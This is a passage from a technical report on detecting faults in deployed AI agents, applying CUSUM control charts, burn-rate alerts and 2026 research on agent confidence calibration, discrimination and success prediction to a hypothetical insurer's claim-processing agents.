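*Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025), a paper on multi-agent systems, also proposes a limit that adjusts itself. It uses a CUSUM whose limit is meant to move until alarms make up a chosen share of all readings. The paper's guarantee covers periods without drift. During a lasting fault, such a limit would presumably keep rising until alarms were as rare as before, much as a rolling baseline absorbs a fault.

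### Splitting the traffic into segments

The small fault is hard to detect because 1,984 unaffected claims dilute it. If a fault hits a share *f* of the traffic and raises the error rate there from *p* to *q*, the overall rate rises by only *f*(*q* − *p*). If the insurer charts the affected claims separately, the rise is the full *q* − *p*, which is 1/*f* times as large. The noise also grows because the chart covers fewer claims, but only by a factor of 1/√*f*. Measured in sigmas, the rise is therefore 1/√*f* times as large. For a share of 0.8%, that is a factor of 11, which increases the rise from 0.84 sigma to 9.4.

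The affected region normally averages 0.64 errors a day among its 16 claims, and 8 during the fault. Under the binomial distribution, an alert set to fire when a region has at least five errors in a day has a 96% chance of firing on the first day of the fault. In a healthy region, the chance of a false alarm is about 0.03% a day, or about one every nine years.

But the insurer doesn't know which region will go wrong, so it has to watch them all. Suppose it has 100 regions of this size and charts the remaining 400 claims separately as one larger group. The 100 regions together then produce about one false alarm a month.

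| Errors that trigger the alert | Chance of an alert on the first day of the fault | False alarms across 100 healthy regions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99% | One every 3 days |
| 5 | 96% | One every 32 days |
| 6 | 89% | One every 430 days |
| 7 | 77% | One every 20 years |

Six errors may be the better threshold. It produces false alarms about as rarely as the CUSUM on the total but usually detects the fault on the first day instead of the twelfth.

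Thresholds for small segments should come from the binomial distribution, not the three-sigma rule used for the big chart. That rule relies on the normal curve, which is a good approximation for 2,000 claims but a poor one for 16. For 16 claims, three sigma above 4% is 18.7%, so three errors would trigger an alert. Healthy regions have three errors often enough that, with 100 regions, the insurer would get two or three false alarms every day.

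The gain also depends on how well the segments match the fault. If the 16 faulty claims are split evenly between two regions, the five-error rule has about a 70% chance of firing on the first day. If they are spread over eight regions, two in each, the chance is about 4% a day, and the rule has little advantage over the CUSUM. A bad import may affect only some regions, but a faulty server or a new agent version affects claims from everywhere. The insurer also needs to split claims by the software version, tool and data file that handled them, and each additional split adds false alarms.

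It takes less work to set an alert on the total and split the errors only after it fires. *Shewhart Control Charts in Phase I*, another textbook chapter, describes a factory that packed orange juice. In one half-hour sample with many defective cans, 30 of the 50 defects were failed seals. These usually point to the operator, and the factory found that an inexperienced temporary worker had been running the machine. In the insurer's case, the alert would still take twelve days to fire. The affected region would then be easy to spot, because it would account for about 96 of some 1,050 errors, or 9% of the errors from less than 1% of the claims.

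### The same fault on the confidence chart

CUSUM works on confidence as well as errors. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) applies it within single agent runs, adding up how far several signals depart from a baseline learned only from healthy runs.

Suppose the assessment agent's confidence averages 0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.10 between claims. The mean of a day's 2,000 claims then has a standard error of 0.10/√2,000 = 0.0022. If confidence drops to 0.60 on the 16 claims involving outdated policies, the daily mean falls by 0.008 × 0.30 = 0.0024, or about 1.07 standard errors, to 0.8976. A daily three-sigma rule would take about 37 days to detect this shift, while a CUSUM with an allowance of half the shift and a limit of 5 standard errors would take about 10.

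In the region's own chart, the mean of 16 claims has a standard error of 0.025, so a fall from 0.90 to 0.60 is 12 standard errors. An alert at 0.80 would almost certainly fire on the first day and would hardly ever fire by mistake. Unlike an alert on errors, it could fire before anybody had checked a claim.

An alert on mean confidence can detect the fault only if the agent becomes less confident on the affected claims. The fall in the overall mean equals three standard errors when the insurer averages (3 × 0.10/(0.008 × *d*))² claims, where *d* is the fall in the mean score of the affected claims. With *d* = 0.30, that is 15,625 claims, or about eight days. With *d* = 0.03, it is about 1.56 million claims, or more than two years. If the agent's mean confidence on the affected claims stays at 0.90 and its scores vary as they did before, *d* is zero and averaging more claims will not reveal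 the fault. Charting the region separately doesn't help, because its mean has not changed.

Upstream corruption may well leave confidence unchanged, because last year's policy looks as complete to the agent as this year's. If half the region's claims are wrong while confidence stays at 0.90, the error chart can still detect the fault once the outcomes are known, but the confidence chart would alert only by chance.

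A slight change in the mix of claims can lower the mean by the same amount as the fault. If the agent is 0.20 less confident on damaged-roof claims than on others, a rise in these claims from 5% to 6.2% of traffic lowers the mean by 0.0024. A CUSUM sensitive enough to detect the small fault would also detect this change.

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) gives some evidence that improving the signal can matter more than improving the alarm rule. It compared ways to find where a model's text begins to contain invented content, with every detector set to the same average run between false alarms. Replacing a simple per-token score with a better one shortened the delay by 12.9 tokens, and adding up the better score with CUSUM saved another 4.5. These are delays within a single text, but the order of priorities is probably similar for the insurer. It would benefit more from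 a confidence score that falls on wrong claims than from a better limit on a score that doesn't.

### Late outcomes, weekly cycles and errors that come together

The figures so far assume that the insurer learns every outcome on the same day. If outcomes arrive three weeks late, every alert on errors comes three weeks later. The regional rule then fires on about day 22 instead of day 1, and the CUSUM on about day 33 instead of day 12. By day 33 the fault has caused errors in about 240 claims, and at least the first three weeks of that damage would have happened under any rule that relies on these outcomes. The insurer should also compare claims of the same age. If it counts each claim as correct until somebody complains, the error count for the most recent days is always too low, which can mask a fault.

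Regular cycles in the error rate cause false alarms. Suppose weekend claims are more complicated, and the agents get 4.6% of them wrong, compared with 3.76% of weekday claims. The average over the week is still 4%, but the normal weekend rate is much closer to the single limit of 5.3%, so false alarms come roughly every two months instead of every two years. On weekdays, the error rate has to rise further before the alert fires. The insurer can compare each Saturday only with earlier Saturdays, but a 28-day baseline contains just four of them.

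A more serious problem is that errors often occur together, but sigma was calculated as if they were independent. One badly scanned form can cause errors throughout a batch, and a change at the model's provider can affect every claim on the same day. If such influences make the underlying error rate vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, in addition to the 0.44 points from chance, the true sigma is √(0.44² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.67 points.

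The limit at 5.3% is then only about two true sigmas above normal, and it produces a false alarm every six weeks. Raising it to three true sigmas, or 6.0%, restores the old rate of false alarms, but the small fault then takes about 139 days to detect instead of 65. A CUSUM retuned to give one false alarm in 490 days takes about 22 days to detect the fault instead of 12. More traffic would not solve the problem, because at 20,000 claims a day the variation from chance would shrink to 0.14 points but the other 0.5 points of variation would remain.

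Engineers at Western Electric knew of this problem in the 1950s, according to Laney's *P-Charts and U-Charts Work (But Only Sometimes)*, which describes charts whose limits sit close to the mean while the points scatter far outside them. It appears mainly when each point contains many items. Minitab's *overdispersion and underdispersion* shows it with about 2,500 items per point, close to the insurer's 2,000 claims. Laney's remedy is to adjust the limits to how much the daily rates actually vary. In the method set out in *Prime Charts for Count Data with Very Large Subgroups*, the operator expresses each rate in theoretical sigmas, averages the absolute differences between neighbouring days, divides by 1.128 and multiplies each limit's distance from the mean by the result. For the insurer, this factor should be about 1.5.

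This correction can fail if bad days follow one another. Neighbouring days are then similar, so the differences between them are small and the limits stay too narrow. CUSUM is affected most because it adds up runs of moderately bad days. The insurer should replay its chosen rule on several months of its own past data and count the alarms before it relies on any figure from a formula.

### Burn-rate alerts

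Site reliability engineers, who keep large websites running, take a different approach to alerts. They first agree on a target, such as 99.9% of requests succeeding over 30 days. The remaining 0.1% is the error budget, the share of requests that may fail in that time. The burn rate is how fast the service uses up this budget. At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts 30 days, and at 10 it lasts three.

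Google's handbook chapter *Alerting on SLOs* recommends four alerts as a starting point. The two fast ones page an engineer immediately, and the two slow ones open a ticket for the next working day. Each fires only if the burn rate is also too high over a window one-twelfth as long, so that the alert stops soon after the problem does. The last column of the table applies Google's thresholds to the insurer's claims, assuming a target of 95% correct.

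| Window | Share of the 30-day budget used | Burn rate | Action | Claim error rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2% | 14.4 | Page | 72% |
| 6 hours | 5% | 6 | Page | 30% |
| 24 hours | 10% | 3 | Ticket | 15% |
| 3 days | 10% | 1 | Ticket | 5% |

With the fault in the large region, 11.4% of claims are wrong, a burn rate of 2.3. This opens a ticket after about ten hours, when the three-day average passes 5%, but never pages anyone. The fault in the small region gives a burn rate of 0.87, so it would trigger an alert only by chance. That is consistent with the insurer's decision to tolerate 5% errors, but it might not be acceptable to the 16 customers a day in the affected region. Burn-rate alerts are useful for judging how urgent a known level of failure is, but CUSUM is better at detecting a change in that level.

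The insurer also has to choose a target that suits its agents. If it sets the target at 96%, the agents' normal error rate uses the whole error budget, and the three-day average is above the alert threshold about half the time. If it sets the target at 90%, the one-hour alert can never fire, as Google points out, because even if the agents got every claim wrong for an hour, they would use only 1.4% of the monthly budget.

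Burn rates work better for technical errors, which the software records at once and which are normally rare. If the policy database has a target of answering 99.9% of lookups and stops working completely, the second failed lookup triggers a page within about two minutes. But the insurer makes only about 83 lookups an hour, so two unrelated failures in the same hour also trigger a page. This would happen about once a week if failures were independent and occurred at exactly the 0.1% rate the target allows. For such small services, Google recommends lowering the target, combining several services, or adding artificial requests. It warns that the complete failure of one service may no longer count as significant once several are combined, which is the same dilution that hid the insurer's small region.

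Google also advises against rules that trigger an alert only after a value has stayed bad for a set time. Google Cloud's sample rule for agent quality works this way. In Google's example, a service fails completely for five minutes out of every ten and never triggers an alert that requires ten bad minutes in a row.

Artificial requests could also help the insurer with late outcomes. It can submit invented claims whose right answers it already knows and learn the same day whether the agents still get them right. These claims have to include policies from the affected region, however. Google warns that successful test requests hide failures when a fault affects only real users.

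## Whether an agent's confidence tracks its success: experiments of 2026

In 2026, several groups of researchers tested whether agents are less confident when they are wrong. They mostly used coding and question-answering tasks, where a program or a known answer shows whether the agent succeeded. Their papers report measures of calibration and of discrimination, and a confidence score can be good on one and poor on the other.

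### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the observed rate of success. A score is perfectly calibrated if the agent succeeds on 70% of the tasks it scores at 70%, on 90% of those it scores at 90%, and so on. To measure departures from this, researchers sort checked outputs into bins by confidence, often ten of them, and calculate the expected calibration error (ECE):

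ECE = Σₘ (*n*ₘ/*n*) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here *n* is the number of outputs and *n*ₘ is the number in bin *m*. Accuracyₘ is the share of outputs in the bin that were right, and confidenceₘ is the mean confidence score of all outputs in the bin. If 500 of 2,000 checked claims fall into a bin with a mean confidence of 0.9, and the agent got 70% of them right, that bin adds 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 to the ECE. Lin and colleagues warn that the result depends on the number and width of the bins, so ECEs from different papers are only roughly comparable.

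Discrimination is how well confidence separates right outputs from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right output has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 means that every right output has higher confidence than every wrong one.

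Suppose three hypothetical agents each assess 2,000 insurance claims and get 1,600 right. Agent A reports 80% confidence on every claim. Agent B reports 95% on 1,600 claims, of which 1,520 are right, and 20% on the other 400, of which 80 are right. Agent C makes the same decisions as B but reports 99% where B reports 95%, and 90% where B reports 20%. The insurer has the budget for people to review 400 claims, so it picks those with the lowest scores.

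| Agent | ECE | AUROC | Errors found among 400 reviewed claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 80% | 0 | 0.50 | About 80 |
| B: 95% or 20% | 0 | 0.875 | 320 |
| C: 99% or 90% | 0.172 | 0.875 | 320 |

Agent A is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help the insurer find failures. Every claim has the same score, so the insurer has to choose the 400 claims at random. The insurer finds as many errors with Agent C's scores as with Agent B's, even though C is badly calibrated.

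The same holds for an alert on the daily mean. Suppose a storm raises the number of difficult claims from 400 to 800 while success within each group stays the same. Overall success then falls from 80% to 65%. A's mean confidence stays at 0.80, B's falls from 0.80 to 0.65, and C's falls only from 0.972 to 0.954. But C's scores vary less between claims, so both falls equal about 22 standard errors of the daily mean. An alert set from past variation would catch either fall immediately.

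Scores like A's also appear in real experiments. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, fitted token probabilities to the known outcomes of past runs and tested the resulting score on new ones. For a DeepSeek model on Python tasks, the ECE was an almost perfect 0.002, but the AUROC was only 0.520. Presumably nearly every run got a score close to the agent's average success rate of 36%. King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, saw the same pattern with newer agents. They scored each agent's final action by the probability another model assigned to it. This score looked well calibrated but ranked successes and failures almost at random.

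### Agents' confidence in their own work

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) measures overconfidence most directly. Three agents attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, whose software problems typically require changes to several files. For each attempt, another agent running the same model estimated the chance of success. It could read the code but not run the tests. In one version it saw only the task and the existing code, and in another it also saw the finished change.

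| Model | Actual success | Mean confidence after the work | AUROC before the work | AUROC after the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Seeing the finished work did not make any model better at distinguishing successful attempts from failed ones. With 100 tasks, the differences are within the margin of error, but the researchers suggest that a plausible solution raises the reviewer's confidence. On one task involving a browser's dark mode, the estimated chance of success was 45% before the work because the agent might not know the exact name of a setting. The estimate rose to 82% after the reviewer saw a neat-looking but incorrect change.

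Overconfidence of this kind is easy to correct if outcomes are available. Platt scaling, which fits a curve from scores to observed success rates, cut GPT-5.2-Codex's ECE from 0.42 to 0.01. It could not improve the AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores, because a curve that always rises leaves that order unchanged.

Asking the reviewer to look for bugs instead of judging whether the change was correct lowered confidence for all three models. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it fell by 11 points on successes and 12 on failures, so the new prompt barely helped separate wrong changes from correct ones. For Claude Opus 4.5, it fell by 8 points on successes and 16 on failures, and AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64, although this gain could be due to chance. An operator who edits the confidence prompt this way will see reported confidence fall even if the agent's work has not changed.

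Confidence scores also depend on when in the run the operator asks for them. Kaddour and colleagues requested confidence estimates after 25%, 50% and 75% of each run. Between the 25% and 75% marks, mean confidence fell from 58% to 17% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 67% to 47% for GPT-5.2-Codex. It fell almost equally in successful and failed runs, so an alert on falling confidence within a run would have interrupted successful runs about as often as failing ones.

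Lin and colleagues asked an agent at every step to estimate its chance of final success. The agent used Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024, to answer 300 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one article. Its estimates had an AUROC of 0.591, compared with 0.562 for a rule that used only the step number. The agent was underconfident by 17 points at step 1 and overconfident by 32 at step 6, the last one allowed. Averaging over all steps hid most of this. After the researchers recalibrated the scores on all steps together, the overall ECE fell from 0.125 to 0.028, but at the worst step it was still 0.260. If the insurer's claims start to need more steps, an average over all steps may change for that reason alone, so charting the confidence attached to the final decision is safer.

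*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that GPT-5.1 agents were overconfident on all five benchmarks, with ECEs between 0.24 and 0.66. These experiments used hard tasks, which affects how much overconfidence they found. An agent that reported 75% on everything would be overconfident by 40 points on tasks where it succeeds 35% of the time, but underconfident by 21 points at the insurer, where the agents are right on 96% of claims. The insurer therefore shouldn't expect the same gap. The low AUROCs are more worrying, because the overall success rate does not directly determine them.

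### Predictors trained on past runs

A separate model can predict an agent's success better than the agent's own confidence score. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) calculated 48 features from the token probabilities of a whole run, including the agent's confidence in the first and last steps, how much the probabilities fluctuated within a step, how they changed between steps and the number of steps. They trained a logistic regression on past runs with known outcomes to weight these features and convert the total into a probability of success. On factual questions, it did better than neural networks when there were only 100 to 400 runs to learn from.

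| Benchmark | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, predictor | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (factual questions) | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

On Humanity's Last Exam, the predictor reduced expected calibration error (ECE) by 95% but improved AUROC by only 0.03. Someone who checked only ECE would miss how little the predictor improved at separating right answers from wrong ones. The outcomes are slightly uncertain because an LLM judge graded the answers, and it agreed with human experts in 90 to 95% of the cases the researchers checked.

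Some of a predictor's success may come from the length of the run. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, 77% of runs that finished in three steps succeeded, compared with 13% of those that reached the six-step limit. A rule based on the total number of steps had an AUROC of 0.645, higher than that of the agent's own estimates, but it could only be applied after the run had ended. Multiplying the confidence scores of each step also tends to give short runs higher scores. *Uncertainty Decomposition* tested this by replacing the step scores with random numbers. The product still had some ability to detect failures on the shopping benchmark WebShop, but little on another benchmark, REAL. Length is a legitimate warning sign, but the insurer can chart the number of steps without a confidence score.

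Activations best distinguished an agent's successes from its failures. Mammen and colleagues tested two methods on three small open models. One measures how far the activations move between steps. The other, an action probe, averages the activations at the end of each action, reduces them to 64 numbers and predicts success with a logistic regression. The agents wrote shell commands (200 tasks), database queries (1,014) and Python functions (971), and automatic tests checked whether they succeeded. The table gives the AUROCs.

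| Model and task | Token probability | Zhang and colleagues' features | Movement of activations | Action probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B, shell | 0.627 | 0.743 | 0.761 | 0.814 |
| Qwen 14B, database | 0.624 | 0.743 | 0.771 | 0.842 |
| Qwen 14B, Python | 0.555 | 0.655 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| Qwen 7B, shell | 0.510 | 0.575 | 0.629 | 0.704 |
| Qwen 7B, database | 0.702 | 0.800 | 0.786 | 0.837 |
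| Qwen 7B, Python | 0.509 | 0.684 | 0.659 | 0.718 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B, shell | 0.482 | 0.698 | 0.727 | 0.650 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B, database | 0.454 | 0.726 | 0.624 | 0.788 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B, Python | 0.520 | 0.645 | 0.670 | 0.784 |

A method based on activations ranked first in every row, but it was not always better calibrated. On database queries with the larger Qwen model, the action probe had a higher expected calibration error (0.055) than token probability (0.018), although it was much better at separating successes from failures. Getting access to activations is a problem, and it is an open question whether these methods work as well on much larger models.

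King and colleagues' own method needs only the text of a finished run, not past outcomes. A second model breaks the statement "the agent accomplished its task" into smaller statements, searches the run for evidence about each, estimates their probabilities and multiplies them. For an insurance claim, the statements might be that the policy belongs to the customer, that it was in force on the day, that it covers the loss and that the amount matches the invoice. If the lookup agent found two customers with the same name and never compared dates of birth, the first statement would count as unverified.

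The researchers tested the method on 2,094 runs by agents using GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiniMax-M3, on software, office and skill-based tasks filtered for difficulty. The method had the lowest ECE on every benchmark. It also had the lowest Brier score, the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). Their best version cost 4 to 7 US cents per estimate, which would be $80 to $140 a day for the insurer's 2,000 claims. Since the method multiplies probabilities, the score depends on how many statements the second model divides the task into. Four statements at 0.95 give 0.81, and six give 0.74. An update to the second model could therefore lower the scores on the chart without any change in the agents.

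Training an agent to predict its own failures has brought modest gains so far. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), training raised the AUROC of a 14-billion-parameter agent's predictions from 0.697 to 0.729 in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. In another simulation, TextWorld, the agent's success rate rose from 15% to 26% during the same kind of training, so a confidence baseline recorded beforehand would be out of date.

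### Agents that repeat the same answer

Agreement among repeated runs loses most of its value as a confidence score when the agent gives nearly the same answer each time. In *Proxy Confidence*, Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026) sampled each agent's tool calls five times. With two sizes of a widely used commercial model, 94 to 96% of the repeated calls were identical, and agreement had an AUROC of only 0.57 to 0.62.

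Agreement between runs can't reveal an error that the agent repeats in every run. Suppose the insurer runs each of its 2,000 assessments five times, and all five runs agree on 1,900 claims. The agent gets 80 claims wrong, including 20 of the 100 on which the runs disagree. Disagreement is a useful warning sign, since 20% of those claims are wrong compared with 3% of the rest. But the other 60 errors have a perfect agreement score, as do 1,840 right decisions. If all disagreements are scored alike, the AUROC is 0.60. Ten runs instead of five would hardly help if the agent misreads "Martyn" as "Martin" every time.

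With more varied open-weight agents, agreement reached 0.76 to 0.81. Across the five agents that Zhao and colleagues tested, agreement worked less well the more often an agent repeated itself (correlation −0.96). An operator who reduces the randomness of a model's output would probably raise the agreement score without improving the decisions.

Agreement between different models doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast either. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, three models estimated the chance of success before the work began. Their estimates fell on the same side of 50% for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared forecasts were right.

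Zhao and colleagues propose using a smaller open model as a proxy. It reads the same request and tool description as the agent, along with the call that the agent wants to make, and calculates how probable that call is. One version compares the probability of each value with and without the request:

score = log P(value | request) − log P(value | no request)

Martin is a common surname, so a model gives it a fairly high probability even without the claim form. The subtraction removes this advantage and leaves the support that comes from the form. If the form has "Martyn", a search for "Martin" should get a low score.

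For the two repetitive agents, this kind of score reached an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.77 and needed one pass of a small model instead of five runs of a large one. On 139 hard coding tasks, a large open model's yes-or-no judgment of the solution reached an AUROC of 0.825, compared with 0.598 for the agent's stated confidence. Across five datasets combined, however, the small model's yes-or-no judgment beat the agent's stated confidence by only 0.022. The approach failed on tau2-bench, a customer-service benchmark where most failures are actions the agent should have taken but didn't, because an omitted action leaves no call to score.

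### When the model or harness changes

Cao's *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (September 2026) tested whether signals that predict success for some agents also predict it for another. The test used 4,989 public runs by ten models on 500 software tasks. The predictor learned from nine models' runs and then forecast the outcomes of the tenth model's runs. It read each run step by step and made a forecast as soon as its confidence in either success or failure reached 95%.

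Success forecasts transferred well on average. Their mean confidence was only 1.9 points above the share of runs that succeeded, while the gap for failure forecasts was 10.6 points. But success forecasts were much worse for one model, gpt-5-mini. The predictor forecast success for 235 gpt-5-mini runs with a mean confidence of 97%, which corresponds to about seven failures. There were 51 failures, a success rate of 78%.

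Part of this gap arose because gpt-5-mini succeeded less often overall than the models in the training data. After Cao corrected for that, a gap of about 14 points persisted even when he changed the training models, the tasks and the threshold. An operator could not make this correction on the first day, because it requires the new agent's outcomes. Failure forecasts for Claude Opus 4.6 also had a lasting gap of 11 points. For most other models the corrected errors were smaller, and Cao found no broad pattern of unreliable transfer.

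A second benchmark, TerminalBench, did not settle whether the two large gaps occur more generally. The predictor made no success forecasts for gpt-5-mini there, and its 45 failure forecasts for Claude Opus 4.6 were too few for a clear result. Cao advises operators to check calibration directly on each new agent system before relying on it. This seems right even though most transfers went well, because the average would not have identified gpt-5-mini as the exception.

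Confidence can also stop tracking success when the tasks change. When Zhang and colleagues trained their predictor on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, and applied it to Humanity's Last Exam, the ECE was 0.457, compared with 0.072 for a predictor trained on the target. AUROC was 0.62 for both, so the transferred predictor ranked answers equally well, but its scores were much further from the actual success rates. Moving from SimpleQA to GPQA worsened both ranking and calibration, with AUROC falling from 0.704 to 0.587. Moving from SimpleQA to HotpotQA, which is more similar, did no harm. If the insurer starts to accept pet claims, its old predictor might still rank them correctly, but the insurer would need checked pet claims to find out.

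There is also evidence that confidence can keep tracking success after a model changes. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) moved a separate confidence model between training stages of the same language model, and the confidence model's AUROC stayed between 0.869 and 0.893. The test used reasoning questions rather than agent tasks, and results were less consistent for some models trained by another method. A predictor may therefore be less likely to lose accuracy after a minor update than after a switch to another model family, but these experiments are too few to rely on that.

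Replacing one agent with another can even move mean confidence and success rate in opposite directions. On Kaddour and colleagues' 100 tasks, switching from Gemini 3 Pro to GPT-5.2-Codex would have lowered mean confidence from 77% to 73% while raising the success rate from 22% to 35%. The reverse switch would have raised confidence while reducing the number of successes by more than a third.

Using the same reviewer for both agents may help. In a smaller test with 25 tasks, Gemini 3 Pro gave a mean confidence of 72% to its own changes and 91% to GPT-5.2-Codex's. GPT-5.2-Codex gave 51% to Gemini 3 Pro's changes and 74% to its own. Both reviewers were far too confident, but both scored the better agent higher. This is weak evidence because the sample is small, but it suggests that the insurer should not replace the working model and the scoring model on the same day.

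The harness, the software that gives the model its instructions, tools and limits, can also affect the quality of an agent's work. *Uncertainty Decomposition* found that instructing an agent to report more about its uncertainty reduced its average success rate from 28.6% to 27.0%. The operator might then get a more detailed confidence chart but slightly worse work. Scoring the decision in a separate call after the run avoids this risk.

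The insurer should start a new series on the chart whenever the model, harness or confidence prompt changes. It can run the old and new versions on the same checked claims and compare their confidence and errors. If the new version is right as often as the old one but its confidence averages 0.85 instead of 0.90, the insurer can reset the baseline to 0.85. If the insurer already submits test claims with known answers, it can repeat the same ones every day and chart the agent's confidence on them too. A sudden shift would reveal a change the provider did not announce.

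### Confidence as a relative signal

The best argument for charting an agent's confidence is that the scores don't have to be calibrated to be useful. A drop from the usual level may be informative even if the level itself is wrong, as long as the score distinguishes right decisions from wrong ones and its relation to success stays stable.

AUROC can be used to estimate how much discrimination an alert needs. If the scores of right and wrong decisions both follow normal curves with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.58 means that the average wrong decision scores 0.29 standard deviations below the average right one, and an AUROC of 0.84 means that it scores 1.41 below. The table applies this to the two import faults from the control-chart example, in which half the claims in a region came out wrong. It shows how many standard errors the daily mean score over 2,000 claims would fall if the new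 errors got the same scores as the agent's ordinary errors.

| AUROC | Small region (0.8% of claims) | Large region (16% of claims) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| 0.58 | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| 0.75 | 0.16 | 3.1 |
| 0.84 | 0.23 | 4.6 |
| For comparison: chart of actual errors | 0.84 | 16.8 |

GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence after the work had an AUROC of 0.58. At that value, a CUSUM would take about 11 days to detect even the fault in the large region, and by then the agents would have made more than 1,600 extra wrong decisions. At 0.84, a daily three-sigma alert would have about a 95% chance of catching that fault on the first day. The fault in the small region would be indistinguishable from ordinary variation at any of these values. With an AUROC of 0.84, charting that region separately would increase the shift in confidence from 0.23 to about 2.6 standard errors. The earlier example, in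 which confidence fell from 0.90 to 0.60, was optimistic, because a drop that large corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.98, higher than any in these experiments.

An agent's stated confidence is the easiest score to collect, but it is a poor basis for monitoring. It often ranks the agent's successes above its failures little better than chance, and recalibration cannot fix that. Monitoring works better when the operator can use activations, a trained predictor or a separate scoring model. These usually reached AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.84, enough to detect a large fault quickly but not a small one.

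The evidence on stability is more mixed. Predictors often kept their ranking across related tasks and successive versions of a model, but some lost calibration or discrimination with no outward sign. The experiments also compared finished runs on benchmarks and did not follow a deployed agent through a fault, which can change the relation between confidence and success. For example, if the insurer's agent applies last year's policies, its errors may receive confidence scores as high as those of its correct decisions, regardless of the AUROC the insurer measured the month before.

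Measuring that AUROC precisely requires checking many cases when errors are rare. Kaddour and colleagues had 35 successes and 65 failures for GPT-5.2-Codex, and the 95% interval for the AUROC of its confidence after the work still ran from 0.46 to 0.70. At the insurer's normal error rate of 4%, people would have to check about 875 randomly chosen claims to find 35 errors.

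## Estimating accuracy from confidence when no outputs are checked

The AUROC from the insurer's checked claims last month measures how well confidence ranked those claims. It doesn't give this week's error rate, because nobody has checked this week's claims yet. But this week's confidence scores are already available.

Researchers working on image and text classifiers have the same problem. A classifier gives a probability to each label in a fixed list, such as "cat" or "dog", and picks one. Its confidence is usually the highest of those probabilities. Several methods use these scores to estimate accuracy on new data that nobody has labeled. They are relevant to alerts because each one converts a drop in confidence into an estimated number of extra errors.

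### From confidence to an estimated error rate

The simplest method, average confidence, estimates accuracy as the mean confidence score. It works only if the scores are calibrated on the new data. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, it would have estimated GPT-5.2-Codex's success rate at 73%, but the agent succeeded on 35% of tasks.

A second method, difference of confidences, corrects for overconfidence that stays constant. It takes the accuracy on a checked sample and subtracts the fall in mean confidence since then. If the agent was right on 90% of checked claims and its mean confidence has fallen from 0.95 to 0.91, the estimate is 86%. This amounts to reading a drop on a confidence chart as an equal drop in accuracy.

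Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed a third method, average thresholded confidence (ATC). It has four steps:

1. Calculate the error rate on a checked sample.
2. Choose a threshold so that the share of checked outputs with lower confidence equals that error rate.
3. Count the share of new outputs that fall below the same threshold.
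4. Take that share as the estimated error rate.

As a formula, with *s* for the confidence score and *t* for the threshold:

choose *t* so that P(*s* < *t*) on checked outputs = error rate on checked outputs

estimated error rate on new outputs = P(*s* < *t*) on new outputs

Suppose the insurer applies ATC to water-damage claims, which its agents get wrong more often than other claims. Its staff check 1,000 of these claims and find 100 errors, or 10%. The 100 decisions with the lowest confidence scores are all below 0.62, so the threshold is 0.62. This week, 68 of the decisions on 400 new water-damage claims score below 0.62, so the ATC estimate of the error rate is 17%. Chance alone would typically move the weekly share by about 1.5 points, so a rise of 7 points is very probably a real change in the scores.

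### What the threshold takes for granted

The estimate can be correct even if some of the 68 low-scoring decisions are right. Suppose that in the checked sample, only 50 of the 100 decisions below the threshold were wrong, and the other 50 errors were among the 900 above it. ATC still estimates a 10% error rate, which is correct because the 50 right decisions below the threshold offset the 50 wrong ones above it. On new claims, the estimate is correct only if the number of right decisions below the threshold still equals the number of wrong ones above it.

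Whether the error rate still equals the share of claims scoring below 0.62 depends on why confidence fell. Suppose the agent approves claims more readily if they come with an invoice from a well-known plumber, and this shortcut is misleading on 20% of claims. All the agent's errors and all its scores below 0.62 occur on those claims. It gets half of them wrong, and half of them score below 0.62. If such claims rise to 34% of the total, the error rate and the share below 0.62 both rise to 17%, so ATC's estimate is exactly right. Garg and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a simplified classifier that uses one reliable clue and one misleading one. They also show that ATC can overestimate accuracy if the new data contain fewer cases in which the reliable clue is strong.

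Now suppose instead that low-scoring claims become more common, while the chance of an error stays the same on each side of the threshold. Half of the 68 claims below it are wrong, which makes 34, and 5.6% of the 332 above it are wrong, which makes about 18. The true error rate is then 13%, but ATC still gives 17% because the insurer's count of low scores is the same in both cases.

The calculation that gives 13% is a simple form of importance reweighting, which takes the error rate in each confidence band from the checked sample and applies it to the new mix of scores. The estimate is correct if the error rate within each band has not changed.

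### Tests on images and text

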